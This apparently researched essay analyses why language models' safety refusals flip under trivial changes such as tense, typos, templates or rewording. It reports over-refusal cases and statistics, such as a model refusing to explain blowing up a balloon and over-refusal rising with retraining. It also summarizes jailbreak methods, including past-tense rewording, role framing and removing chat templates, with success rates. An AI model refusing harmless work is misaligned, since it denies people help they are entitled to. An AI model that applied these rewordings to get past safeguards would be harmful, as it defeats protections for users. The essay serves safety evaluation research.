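# What the fragility of safety behavior under trivial perturbations reveals about learned values

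## What safety training does and what a fragile refusal could mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Before a company offers one to the public as an assistant, it gives the model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer acceptable ones. A reply that declines to give what the user asked for is a refusal. Refusals are fragile, in that a model may refuse a request and then answer it after a change that has no bearing on whether it deserves an answer, such as a different tense, a typing error or a new layout. Such a change is a trivial perturbation, and a switch between refusal and compliance, in either direction, across two versions of one request is a flip. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that several leading models of that year often answered harmful questions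 in the past tense that they refused in the present.

Flips raise a question about values because developers describe the training in terms of values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the aim as "an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. If a model's refusals depend on the tense of a verb, it may not have acquired those values, or it may have acquired them but something keeps them from shaping its reply. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

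### From text prediction to refusal

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in documents from a huge collection, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to improve the predictions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that good prediction requires more than grammar. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some version of multiplication, and to continue a story about two colleagues after the same job, it needs some grasp of what each of them wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which can already serve as a rough assistant if someone gives it a transcript in which an "Assistant" answers helpfully and lets it write the next turn. Developers want something more dependable, so they train it further on dialogues.

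The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests and pair each with the reply it should get, which for a harmful request is a refusal, often a stock apology followed by a reason. Training then lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t of the desired reply, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. In words: the model becomes more likely to write this reply to this request, one token at a time. Nothing in the formula mentions harm. Whatever separates the requests that call for a refusal from the rest, the model has to pick up from the examples.

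Developers also train models on preferences. People or another AI model compare replies and choose the better one. In one common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several replies to the same request and a scorer gives each a reward R. A reply's advantage is, in essence, (R − mean) / standard deviation, using the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every reply in the group gets the maximum reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that request, even if its replies scored well for the wrong reason.

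Too much of this training, or the wrong kind, produces over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on typical refusals and then asked it how to blow up a balloon. It replied that it could not give information on anything that might cause harm. If the same model explained how to *inflate* a balloon, that would be a flip between two wordings of the same harmless request.

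Commercial models now rarely make mistakes this crude. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0% for Claude Fable 5.1 through its programming interface and 0.34% on the consumer site claude.ai. The model gave no harmful help in response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the interface and 99.53% on the site. Both settings use the same weights, but the site adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, some of which concern safety. A system prompt is a larger change than a trivial perturbation, but the gap of almost five points suggests how much a model's conduct depends on text the user never typed.

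More such text comes from the chat template. Software wraps each message in fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The model receives one run of tokens containing a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that ends it, and usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it if that last marker is missing. The markers are purely a convention, and the guide shows two assistants built on the same base model that use quite different ones. But the examples in safety training normally have this wrapping, so a model could learn to refuse only where the wrapping is present.

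### A test with two sides

Counting flips is not enough, because a model that refuses everything or answers everything never flips. Ideally, a model has a robust disposition, meaning that its behavior stays the same when irrelevant features change and responds when morally relevant ones do. The worry is that it has instead learned a surface heuristic, a rule based on features of form, such as words, tense or layout, that were correlated with harm in training. A model that relied purely on such a heuristic would change its behavior when the form changed but not when only the meaning did.

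Suppose a host asks a cooking assistant for an almond cake recipe for a guest, and the assistant should supply it if the guest loves almonds but decline if she is allergic to them. Varying the request's form and meaning separately gives four versions.

| Request | Right reply | Rule "refuse tidy sentences" | Rule "always answer" | Rule "refuse at the word *allergic*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Please give me an almond cake recipe for my guest. She loves almonds." | answer | refuse | answer | answer |
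| New form, same meaning: "almond cake recipe for my guest pls!! she LOVES almonds" | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Same form, new meaning: "Please give me an almond cake recipe for my guest. She is allergic to almonds." | refuse | refuse | answer | refuse |
| New form, new meaning: "almond cake recipe for my guest pls!! she's ALLERGIC to almonds" | refuse | answer | answer | refuse |

A robust disposition gives the right reply in every cell. The layout rule gets two cells right by accident, and its reply changes whenever the typing does. The rule that always answers is also stable under changes of form, so stability alone proves little. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that give a model a taste for risk and then check that its choice of phone-case color stays the same. A model that ignored the description of risk would pass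 that check, so the experiments must also test whether its choices about risk change.

As the last column shows, a rule keyed to a single word passes all four cells. To expose it, a tester needs requests where the word appears without the danger, such as a guest who is allergic to cats, or the danger appears without the word, such as a guest whose throat swells up when she eats almonds. A two-sided test rules out only the heuristics whose cues the tester thought to vary.

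This test design predates the debate about refusals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking language software with invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, where it should move in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment-rating program did badly on both, which shows that one system can be oversensitive to form and insensitive to content. Swapping one place name for another in messages to airlines changed the rating in 20.8% of cases, and adding a plainly negative sentence, such as "You are lame", made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%.

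For moral decisions, the second half of the test also helps distinguish moral competence from moral performance. In an interview with the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May describes performance as producing appropriate outputs and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Correct refusals show performance, but if they also change when the relevant facts change, and only then, they are at least evidence of competence.

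### Shortcuts and mismatched generalization

Shortcut learning is machine learning's general explanation for why a model would end up with a rule about words or layout when its developers wanted one about harm. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea to connect many separate failures. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorts new pictures of this kind correctly, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well, based on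 shape, position, or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have told these rules apart. Real systems also learn shortcuts. One network recognized cows reliably on grass but failed when the cow stood on a beach.

The parallel with refusals is close. If the harmful requests in a training set mostly contain alarming words and come in one format, a model can score well by learning "refuse harm", "refuse alarming words" or "refuse this sort of text in this format", and a benchmark written in the same style cannot show which it learned. Less conspicuous wording can also become a cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and examines the remaining text. In the models' internal states, harmless requests that the models rejected lay closer to this remaining text than harmless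 requests that they accepted did.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *DeShortcut-Align*. They distinguish a request's intent from its shortcut features, such as formatting and sensitive vocabulary. Both predict when to refuse, but the shortcut features are much simpler, so the model learns them first. Rewards then reach their ceiling and the learning signal fades, as the advantage formula implies, before the model has made much use of intent. During the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning, over-refusal rose, as did the gap between the model's safety with and without its template. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift from formatting to vocabulary. After that, the reward was nearly flat. Their interpretation is plausible, but a model that was becoming more cautious across the board would also refuse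 more harmless requests and depend less on its template.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an earlier explanation, proposing two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization, where pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model responds competently but without safety considerations to inputs it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem unless safety training became as broad and sophisticated as the models' abilities.

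Mismatched generalization remains a useful idea, but it applied most clearly to very unusual inputs, and the past tense is ordinary English. If a change of tense can put a request outside what safety training covers, the limits of that coverage are odd, and the 2023 account does little to explain them. It shows where refusals fail without establishing what the model learned in the cases where they work.

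### Three accounts of a flip

One explanation for a fragile refusal is that the model learned little more than surface heuristics, such as refusing when a certain cue appears. If so, it should answer harmful requests that lack the cue and refuse harmless ones that contain it. Changing the morally relevant content while keeping the cue should make little difference. Retraining on counterexamples should correct the model's response to the cue they cover, but not to similar cues.

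A second account is that the model did learn a value, in the modest sense that it distinguishes harmful requests by their content and has some tendency to act on the distinction, but the value is weakly connected to behavior. One version is shallow alignment, the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. If the second account is right, the model's internal representation of harm should stay the same across rewordings while the reply changes, and a model that wrongly answers a request may still classify it correctly when asked to judge it instead. Marks and colleagues describe a harmless case of such a disconnection, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, opened its reply with "No", and then corrected itself.

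Models' stated intentions can also fail to match their behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.47 when both came from the same session, but were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07) when they came from separate sessions. Even the higher figure is weak evidence for an underlying value, because within a session the model's earlier statement is still in its context, and the model may just be staying consistent with that text.

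The third account starts from the persona, the character a model plays in a conversation, by default the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a great many characters and that later training refines one of them. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character would give this reply to this request. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some support: after training on stories whose characters reacted differently to a trigger, such as being forbidden to recommend something, the assistant reacted like the character that most resembled an assistant. It did so even when the trigger came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations. If refusing belongs to a persona and its usual context, flips should cluster around changes that affect who seems to be speaking, such as a new role or a missing template,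 and other traits like tone and self-description should shift along with the refusal. A typing error should do very little. (Whether a trait confined in this way deserves the name of a value is a question that philosophers also ask about human character.)

Marks and colleagues allow that some flips have nothing to do with character. They suggest that gibberish strings which unlock harmful answers exploit bugs in the model, so that it still plays the assistant but plays it badly. That may well be right, but it lets defenders of the persona account explain almost any flip as bad acting, unless they say beforehand which perturbations should cause it.

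A single flip is consistent with all of these accounts. In the balloon example, the model refuses when the question says "blow up" and answers when it says "inflate". Perhaps the phrase "blow up" was associated with harm in training and triggers the refusal by itself. The model may instead represent both questions as harmless, but its habit of opening with an apology still leads to a refusal in one case. Or the stock refusals in its training may have made the assistant an anxious character who is alarmed by the first phrasing. The flip may even be chance, since models usually pick their tokens partly at random and the same question can get different replies.

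Distinguishing the accounts requires looking at patterns over many flips, and sometimes also at the model's internals. For example, suppose a model answers harmful requests once the chat template is removed. The template's markers may have been a cue for refusing, or they may have indicated that the assistant was speaking. Counting the answers can't distinguish these explanations. One would have to check whether the rest of the assistant's character disappeared along with the refusals, and whether the model still represented the requests as harmful while answering them.

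## How refusal flips are counted and how much of the flipping is noise

To find a flip, a researcher sends a model two versions of a request and compares the labels on the replies. The labels come from a judge, which may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases, or another language model. The labels can differ even when the new wording had no effect, because the model may have picked different tokens by chance or the judge may have labeled two equivalent replies differently. As a control, the researcher can send the identical request again. The share of labels that flip under repetition is the noise floor, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

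### Sampling, temperature and seeds

At each step of a reply, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose only two tokens could start the reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, it refuses 88% of the time at temperature 1, 95% at 0.7 and almost always at 0.3. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). At any other temperature, the software draws each token using a random number generator. The generator's starting number, the seed, fixes the whole series of draws, so a new seed gives a new attempt.

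Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each, for 20 replies per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its 20 replies that carry the most common label, so 17 refusals, two partial answers and one full answer give 17/20 = 0.85. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

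| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes are milder than a switch from refusal to a full answer. Over all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but the figure falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal. The other 13.5% of prompts only moved between refusal and a hedged, partial answer.

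The flips in the first row are unexpected, since a seed has no role in greedy decoding. The judge explains some of them, because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen picked out the prompts to which a model had given five character-for-character identical replies at temperature 0. Llama had 643 of these, and the judge gave mixed labels to one. Qwen 2.5 had 154, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. So at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. The true number could be much higher, since at the same error rate across all 876 prompts, the judge alone would produce about 51 mixed sets of labels.

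Claude found flips on 27.3% of prompts for the Llama model being tested, while a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found flips on 32% using the same replies. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both labeled, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both labeled most replies as refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been, which gives (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

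### Flips from rounding errors

The rest of the explanation for flips at temperature 0 is probably rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab paper that says identical requests get different replies mainly because batch size changes with server load. When the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

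Most of these differences don't change whether the model refuses. In the repeated greedy runs of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of replies were identical, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Roughly equal numbers of verdicts changed to and from refusal, so a model's overall refusal rate could look steady even when individual verdicts changed.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) deliberately varied the batch, using greedy decoding and three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. An automatic scorer found that the label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary questions of knowledge and reasoning. Scoring errors inflated the safety rate. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips and found only 17 genuine; the errors included cases where the model had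 refused both times in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it depends on one reader's judgment. A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than the others, and changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81.

Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases on software modified to give the same arithmetic result whatever the batch size. The standard software had produced 22 flips in these cases, but the modified software produced none, and no reply changed by a single character. So for these small models on this hardware, the flips came from differences in arithmetic between batch sizes.

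A rounding error has nothing to do with harm, so it can only overturn a refusal if refusing and answering were almost tied. Likewise, when a typo or a change of tense flips the response to a request that was already close to a tie, the rewording may have had only a small effect, and the near-tie is the more interesting finding.

### Rewording against plain repetition

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured both kinds of flip on the same requests. They took 370 harmful requests and wrote four other versions of each: a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0. For two of the models, they also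 sent the original wording five times.

In GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two models on which repetition was tested, repeating a request unchanged never turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording. Rewording the request turned a safe reply into an unsafe one for 9.2% of requests to GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% of requests to DeepSeek-V3. Across all five models, the rate under rewording ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The number of attempts cannot explain the difference, because each request had five chances to flip under repetition and only four under rewording.

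Larsen's noise floor of 5% to 12% and Zhou and colleagues' floor of zero come from counting different things. Larsen counted any change among three labels. Zhou and colleagues counted only new replies with usable harmful content, and their judge ran at temperature 0. The noise floor depends on the model, the labels and the judge, so a floor measured in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another.

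None of the four rewordings made every model less safe. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original, and six showed a significant difference, mostly toward less unsafe compliance. Only one model, GPT-4o-mini, became significantly less safe in Chinese. A Chinese translation removes every English alarm word, so these models cannot have learned mainly a rule based on English words, though they may have learned Chinese alarm words as well. The flips went both ways. Models answered 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts in the original wording but refused them in at least one reworded version. This looks more like an imprecise boundary between answering and refusing than a general loss of caution.

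Comparing rewording with plain repetition can show that wording matters, but not which feature of the wording matters. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first result would look like gender bias. The paper also reanalyzed an earlier study of medical decisions against a paraphrase baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. By the same logic, a claim about the past tense in particular, such as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, needs a comparison with other rewordings of the same requests as well as with plain repetition.

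### Repeated attempts and concentrated risk

Flip rates also depend on the denominator. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with requests that the models had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, and sent 25 variants of each. Each variant gave the model a role, changed the scale or level of detail, added limits, made the request hypothetical, or made it more abstract. Heverin coded the replies by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.37% of the variants and GPT-4.1 with 5.28%. But GPT-4o complied at least partly with one or more variants of 27.7% of its original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

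Heverin summarizes the instability with Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of replies in each category. A request that the model refuses in all 25 variants has an entropy of 0. One with 24 refusals and one full answer has −(0.96 × log₂ 0.96 + 0.04 × log₂ 0.04) ≈ 0.24 bits, and an even split among the three categories would give the maximum, 1.58. Pooling all of GPT-4o's replies gives shares of 95.63%, 0.98% and 3.38%, and an entropy of 0.29, against 0.35 for GPT-4.1. The pooled figure is hard to interpret, since many requests with a slight risk and a few requests with a high risk can produce the same value.

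Some arithmetic on repeated attempts separates these two cases. If every variant has the same probability q of getting through, independently of the others, then the probability that none of k variants gets through is (1 − q)^k, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

For GPT-4o, q = 0.0437 and k = 25 give 1 − 0.9563²⁵ ≈ 0.67, so about 44 of the 65 requests should have flipped at least once, but only 18 did. For GPT-4.1, the formula predicts 74%, or 49 of 66, and 21 flipped.

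The shortfall means that the flips were concentrated. GPT-4o's 71 flips fell on 18 requests, about four each, and repeat flips don't add to the count of affected requests. The other 47 requests did not flip under any of the 25 variants. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests received an unsafe reply in at least one of their five versions, whereas 26% to 58% would have if the versions had failed independently. It is therefore misleading to call a model's refusals uniformly fragile, since most hold up well under this sort of rewording and only a minority do not.

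The content of a request predicted flips better than its phrasing. Heverin reports that variants asking for the text of a ransomware note succeeded 16.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 24.0% with GPT-4.1, while variants asking for malware code never succeeded with either model. The type of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect (Cramér's V was below 0.09 for both models, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). In Larsen's results, stability also depended heavily on topic. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% had a stability index below 0.8, whereas none of the 15 about self-harm did. The harm of reproducing a song lyric is much more debatable than the harm of encouraging self-injury, so the models' responses were least consistent where people might also disagree.

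This counts somewhat against the view that refusals depend on phrasing alone. But topics differ in vocabulary as well as in meaning, and Larsen found that prompts with openly harmful words were slightly more stable. A refusal rule triggered by the word "malware" would also refuse malware requests consistently and ransom note requests inconsistently.

Some of Heverin's flips may not be failures, either. Heverin describes the variants as keeping the same intent, but making a request more abstract or adding limits, such as asking for a high-level or non-operational description, can turn a harmful request into an acceptable one. A model with a robust disposition should answer some of these. Heverin also reports no baseline of identical repeats, so an unknown part of the 4.37% and 5.28% is noise. The concentration of flips in certain requests is still informative, because noise spread evenly over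 all requests would have produced a pattern much closer to the formula's.

### Format effects and rigid scoring

The worry that models are too sensitive to the form of a prompt began with ordinary tests of ability. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the spacing, separators, capitalization and numbering of the prompts in 53 tasks without changing their content. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. That case was extreme, and with ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions still showed substantial gaps.

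Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the permitted options, or by searching its text for an answer in a fixed form, and a model that gives the right answer in another form loses the point. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared Gemma 2's answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

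But average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. In 73% of cases the answers were all right or all wrong, while in the other 27% correctness varied with the template. They treat the 73% as a sign of stability, which is reasonable for ranking models. The 27% matters more for studying refusals, because a flip is a change in the response to a single request. Some of these changes may be noise, since Hua and colleagues do not compare them with a baseline of repeated identical prompts. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that most models vary their answers when a benchmark question is paraphrased, and that even the steadiest are not perfectly consistent.

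Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusal flips in Kadadekar's study disappeared on inspection, because the scorer had counted reworded refusals as flips. Rigid scoring can also miss unsafe replies. A program that Zhou and colleagues used to search for fixed phrases flagged fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe, while the average for each version from their judge model was between 8% and 13%.

The remedy carries over less well to refusals. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched it. A judge of refusals has no correct answer to compare against, so it has to decide whether a hedged or partial reply gives harmful help, and surface features of the reply can sway that decision.

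### Judges with the same weakness

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models by giving them two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the front. The harmful content was identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer, and most of the other judges also favored it, but Command R strongly favored the copy without the apology. Larger judges were not reliably better. Three of the 11 changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts when they were given the same material again at temperature 0.

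Style has a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a model to rewrite replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labelers confirmed that the rewriting almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. The widely used HarmBench judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Rewriting them as bullet points made little difference to how many it missed.

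These errors are worse than random noise because they can vary with the perturbation. If a new phrasing leads the model to answer with a story, a judge that tends to score stories as harmless will undercount harmful answers and make the model look more robust than it is. If the new phrasing leads the model to drop its usual apology, the judge may report a flip even though the substance of the reply has hardly changed. Repeating the identical request exposes neither problem, because the style of the reply stays roughly the same.

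A classifier can mislabel even a plain refusal. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied guard models, which screen an assistant's replies for safety. One scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 out of 1 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos then trained six guard models to score paraphrases alike, and the average rate of label changes fell in all of them, in one case from 28% to 9%. Their simplest method, which trained each score toward the average for its set of paraphrases, also gave consistent labels, but partly by pushing every score toward "safe", and accuracy dropped.

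The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions and compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement with itself on identical instructions, subtracting one from the other. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, which covered factual accuracy, coherence, relevance and preference rather than safety. The paper also notes that a judge that often contradicts itself on identical instructions has little agreement left to lose, so it can appear insensitive to wording just because it is noisy. Subtracting a noise floor from a model's flips at a high temperature can mislead in the same way.

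Checking the judge against people separately for each kind of perturbation is a partial safeguard. Zhou and colleagues did this with 185 replies, and kappa between the judge and a human annotator on unsafe compliance was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixture. With one annotator and a small sample this is not conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that judge error accounts for most of their 5% to 13%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, so a reported flip is more likely to be real on a request about violence than on a request for investment advice.

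## Changes of wording and context

The past-tense study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion is probably the best-known example of fragile refusals. Its results are hard to interpret because it combines repeated attempts, model judges and a rewording that may change what the user is asking for. The basic finding holds up, but the reported rise in GPT-4o's compliance from 1% to 88% overstates the effect of tense alone.

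### Harmful questions in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They sent the questions to eight models at temperature 1. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the request as answered if at least one reply was unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered. GPT-4 judged the replies for every column except the last.

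| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense (Llama 3 70B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 | 51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 39 | 82 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 42 | 83 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 | 56 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. A third judge, a program that searches for stock phrases, put GPT-4o at 73%. But it also flagged 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as unsafe, while both model judges flagged 1%, so its figures are weak evidence on their own. The past tense increased compliance in every model according to all three judges.

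Allowing 20 attempts per request also inflates the figures. GPT-4o answered 57% of the past-tense questions on a single attempt, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests. Chance can't explain this 56-point gap, which is far larger than the flip rates in Larsen's repeated runs at the same temperature. As in Heverin's study, some requests were much more resistant than others. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 attempts would have got an answer to practically every request, but GPT-4o never answered 12 of the 100.

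The future-tense experiment compares the past tense with another rewording. Both versions turn a request into a question about what people did or will do, so any effect they share can't come from the past tense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost the whole effect was specific to the past tense, which reached 53% against 5% for the future. For GPT-4o, the future tense alone reached 61%, so most of the effect may come from asking an indirect question. For R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist attacks that append gibberish, the two tenses had nearly the same effect, and the other two judges scored the future tense slightly higher.

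Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the gap between the tenses. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about the past as more benign. Under the first explanation, the models rely on a surface heuristic. The second would mean that they respond to what the tense implies but draw too generous a conclusion from it.

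### Whether a question about the past is the same request

A change of tense is a trivial perturbation when the user wants knowledge, but it may change the request when the user wants a piece of writing. "How do I bake rye bread?" and "How did people bake rye bread last year?" have the same good answer. But "Write a rude limerick about my boss" is a request for a limerick, and a good answer to "How did people write rude limericks about their bosses?" need not contain one. JailbreakBench contains both kinds of request.

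The scoring in the past-tense study partly guards against this problem. The judge compared each reply with the original harmful request, so a harmless history lesson should not have counted as unsafe. A reply that did count gave roughly what was originally requested, and the past-tense wording doesn't justify giving it.

The same scoring makes some of the apparent resistance ambiguous. The past tense worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the rewording tended to fail on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. The model may have refused these requests, or it may have answered the historical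 question harmlessly, which the judge would have been right not to count as unsafe.

OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview give a better view of what happens because they write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and users can see a summary of it. They answered 84% and 78% of the past-tense questions over 20 attempts when GPT-4 was the judge, but both answered 50% when Llama 3 70B was. Many of the replies were of little use to someone with bad intentions, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. In the successful cases, the summary typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, and the model then treated it as a matter of history and sometimes gave more detail than it should have. The models seem to have misjudged how much a historical framing excuses, since they would have had no reason to mention the harm if they had missed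 it because a cue was absent.

But o1 also had a separate input filter, which blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. Some of the difference a user would see between the tenses therefore came from the filter rather than the model.

### Retraining on the past tense

If the weakness came from missing training examples, adding them should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal, and mixed these with ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless requests.

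| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense questions answered (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

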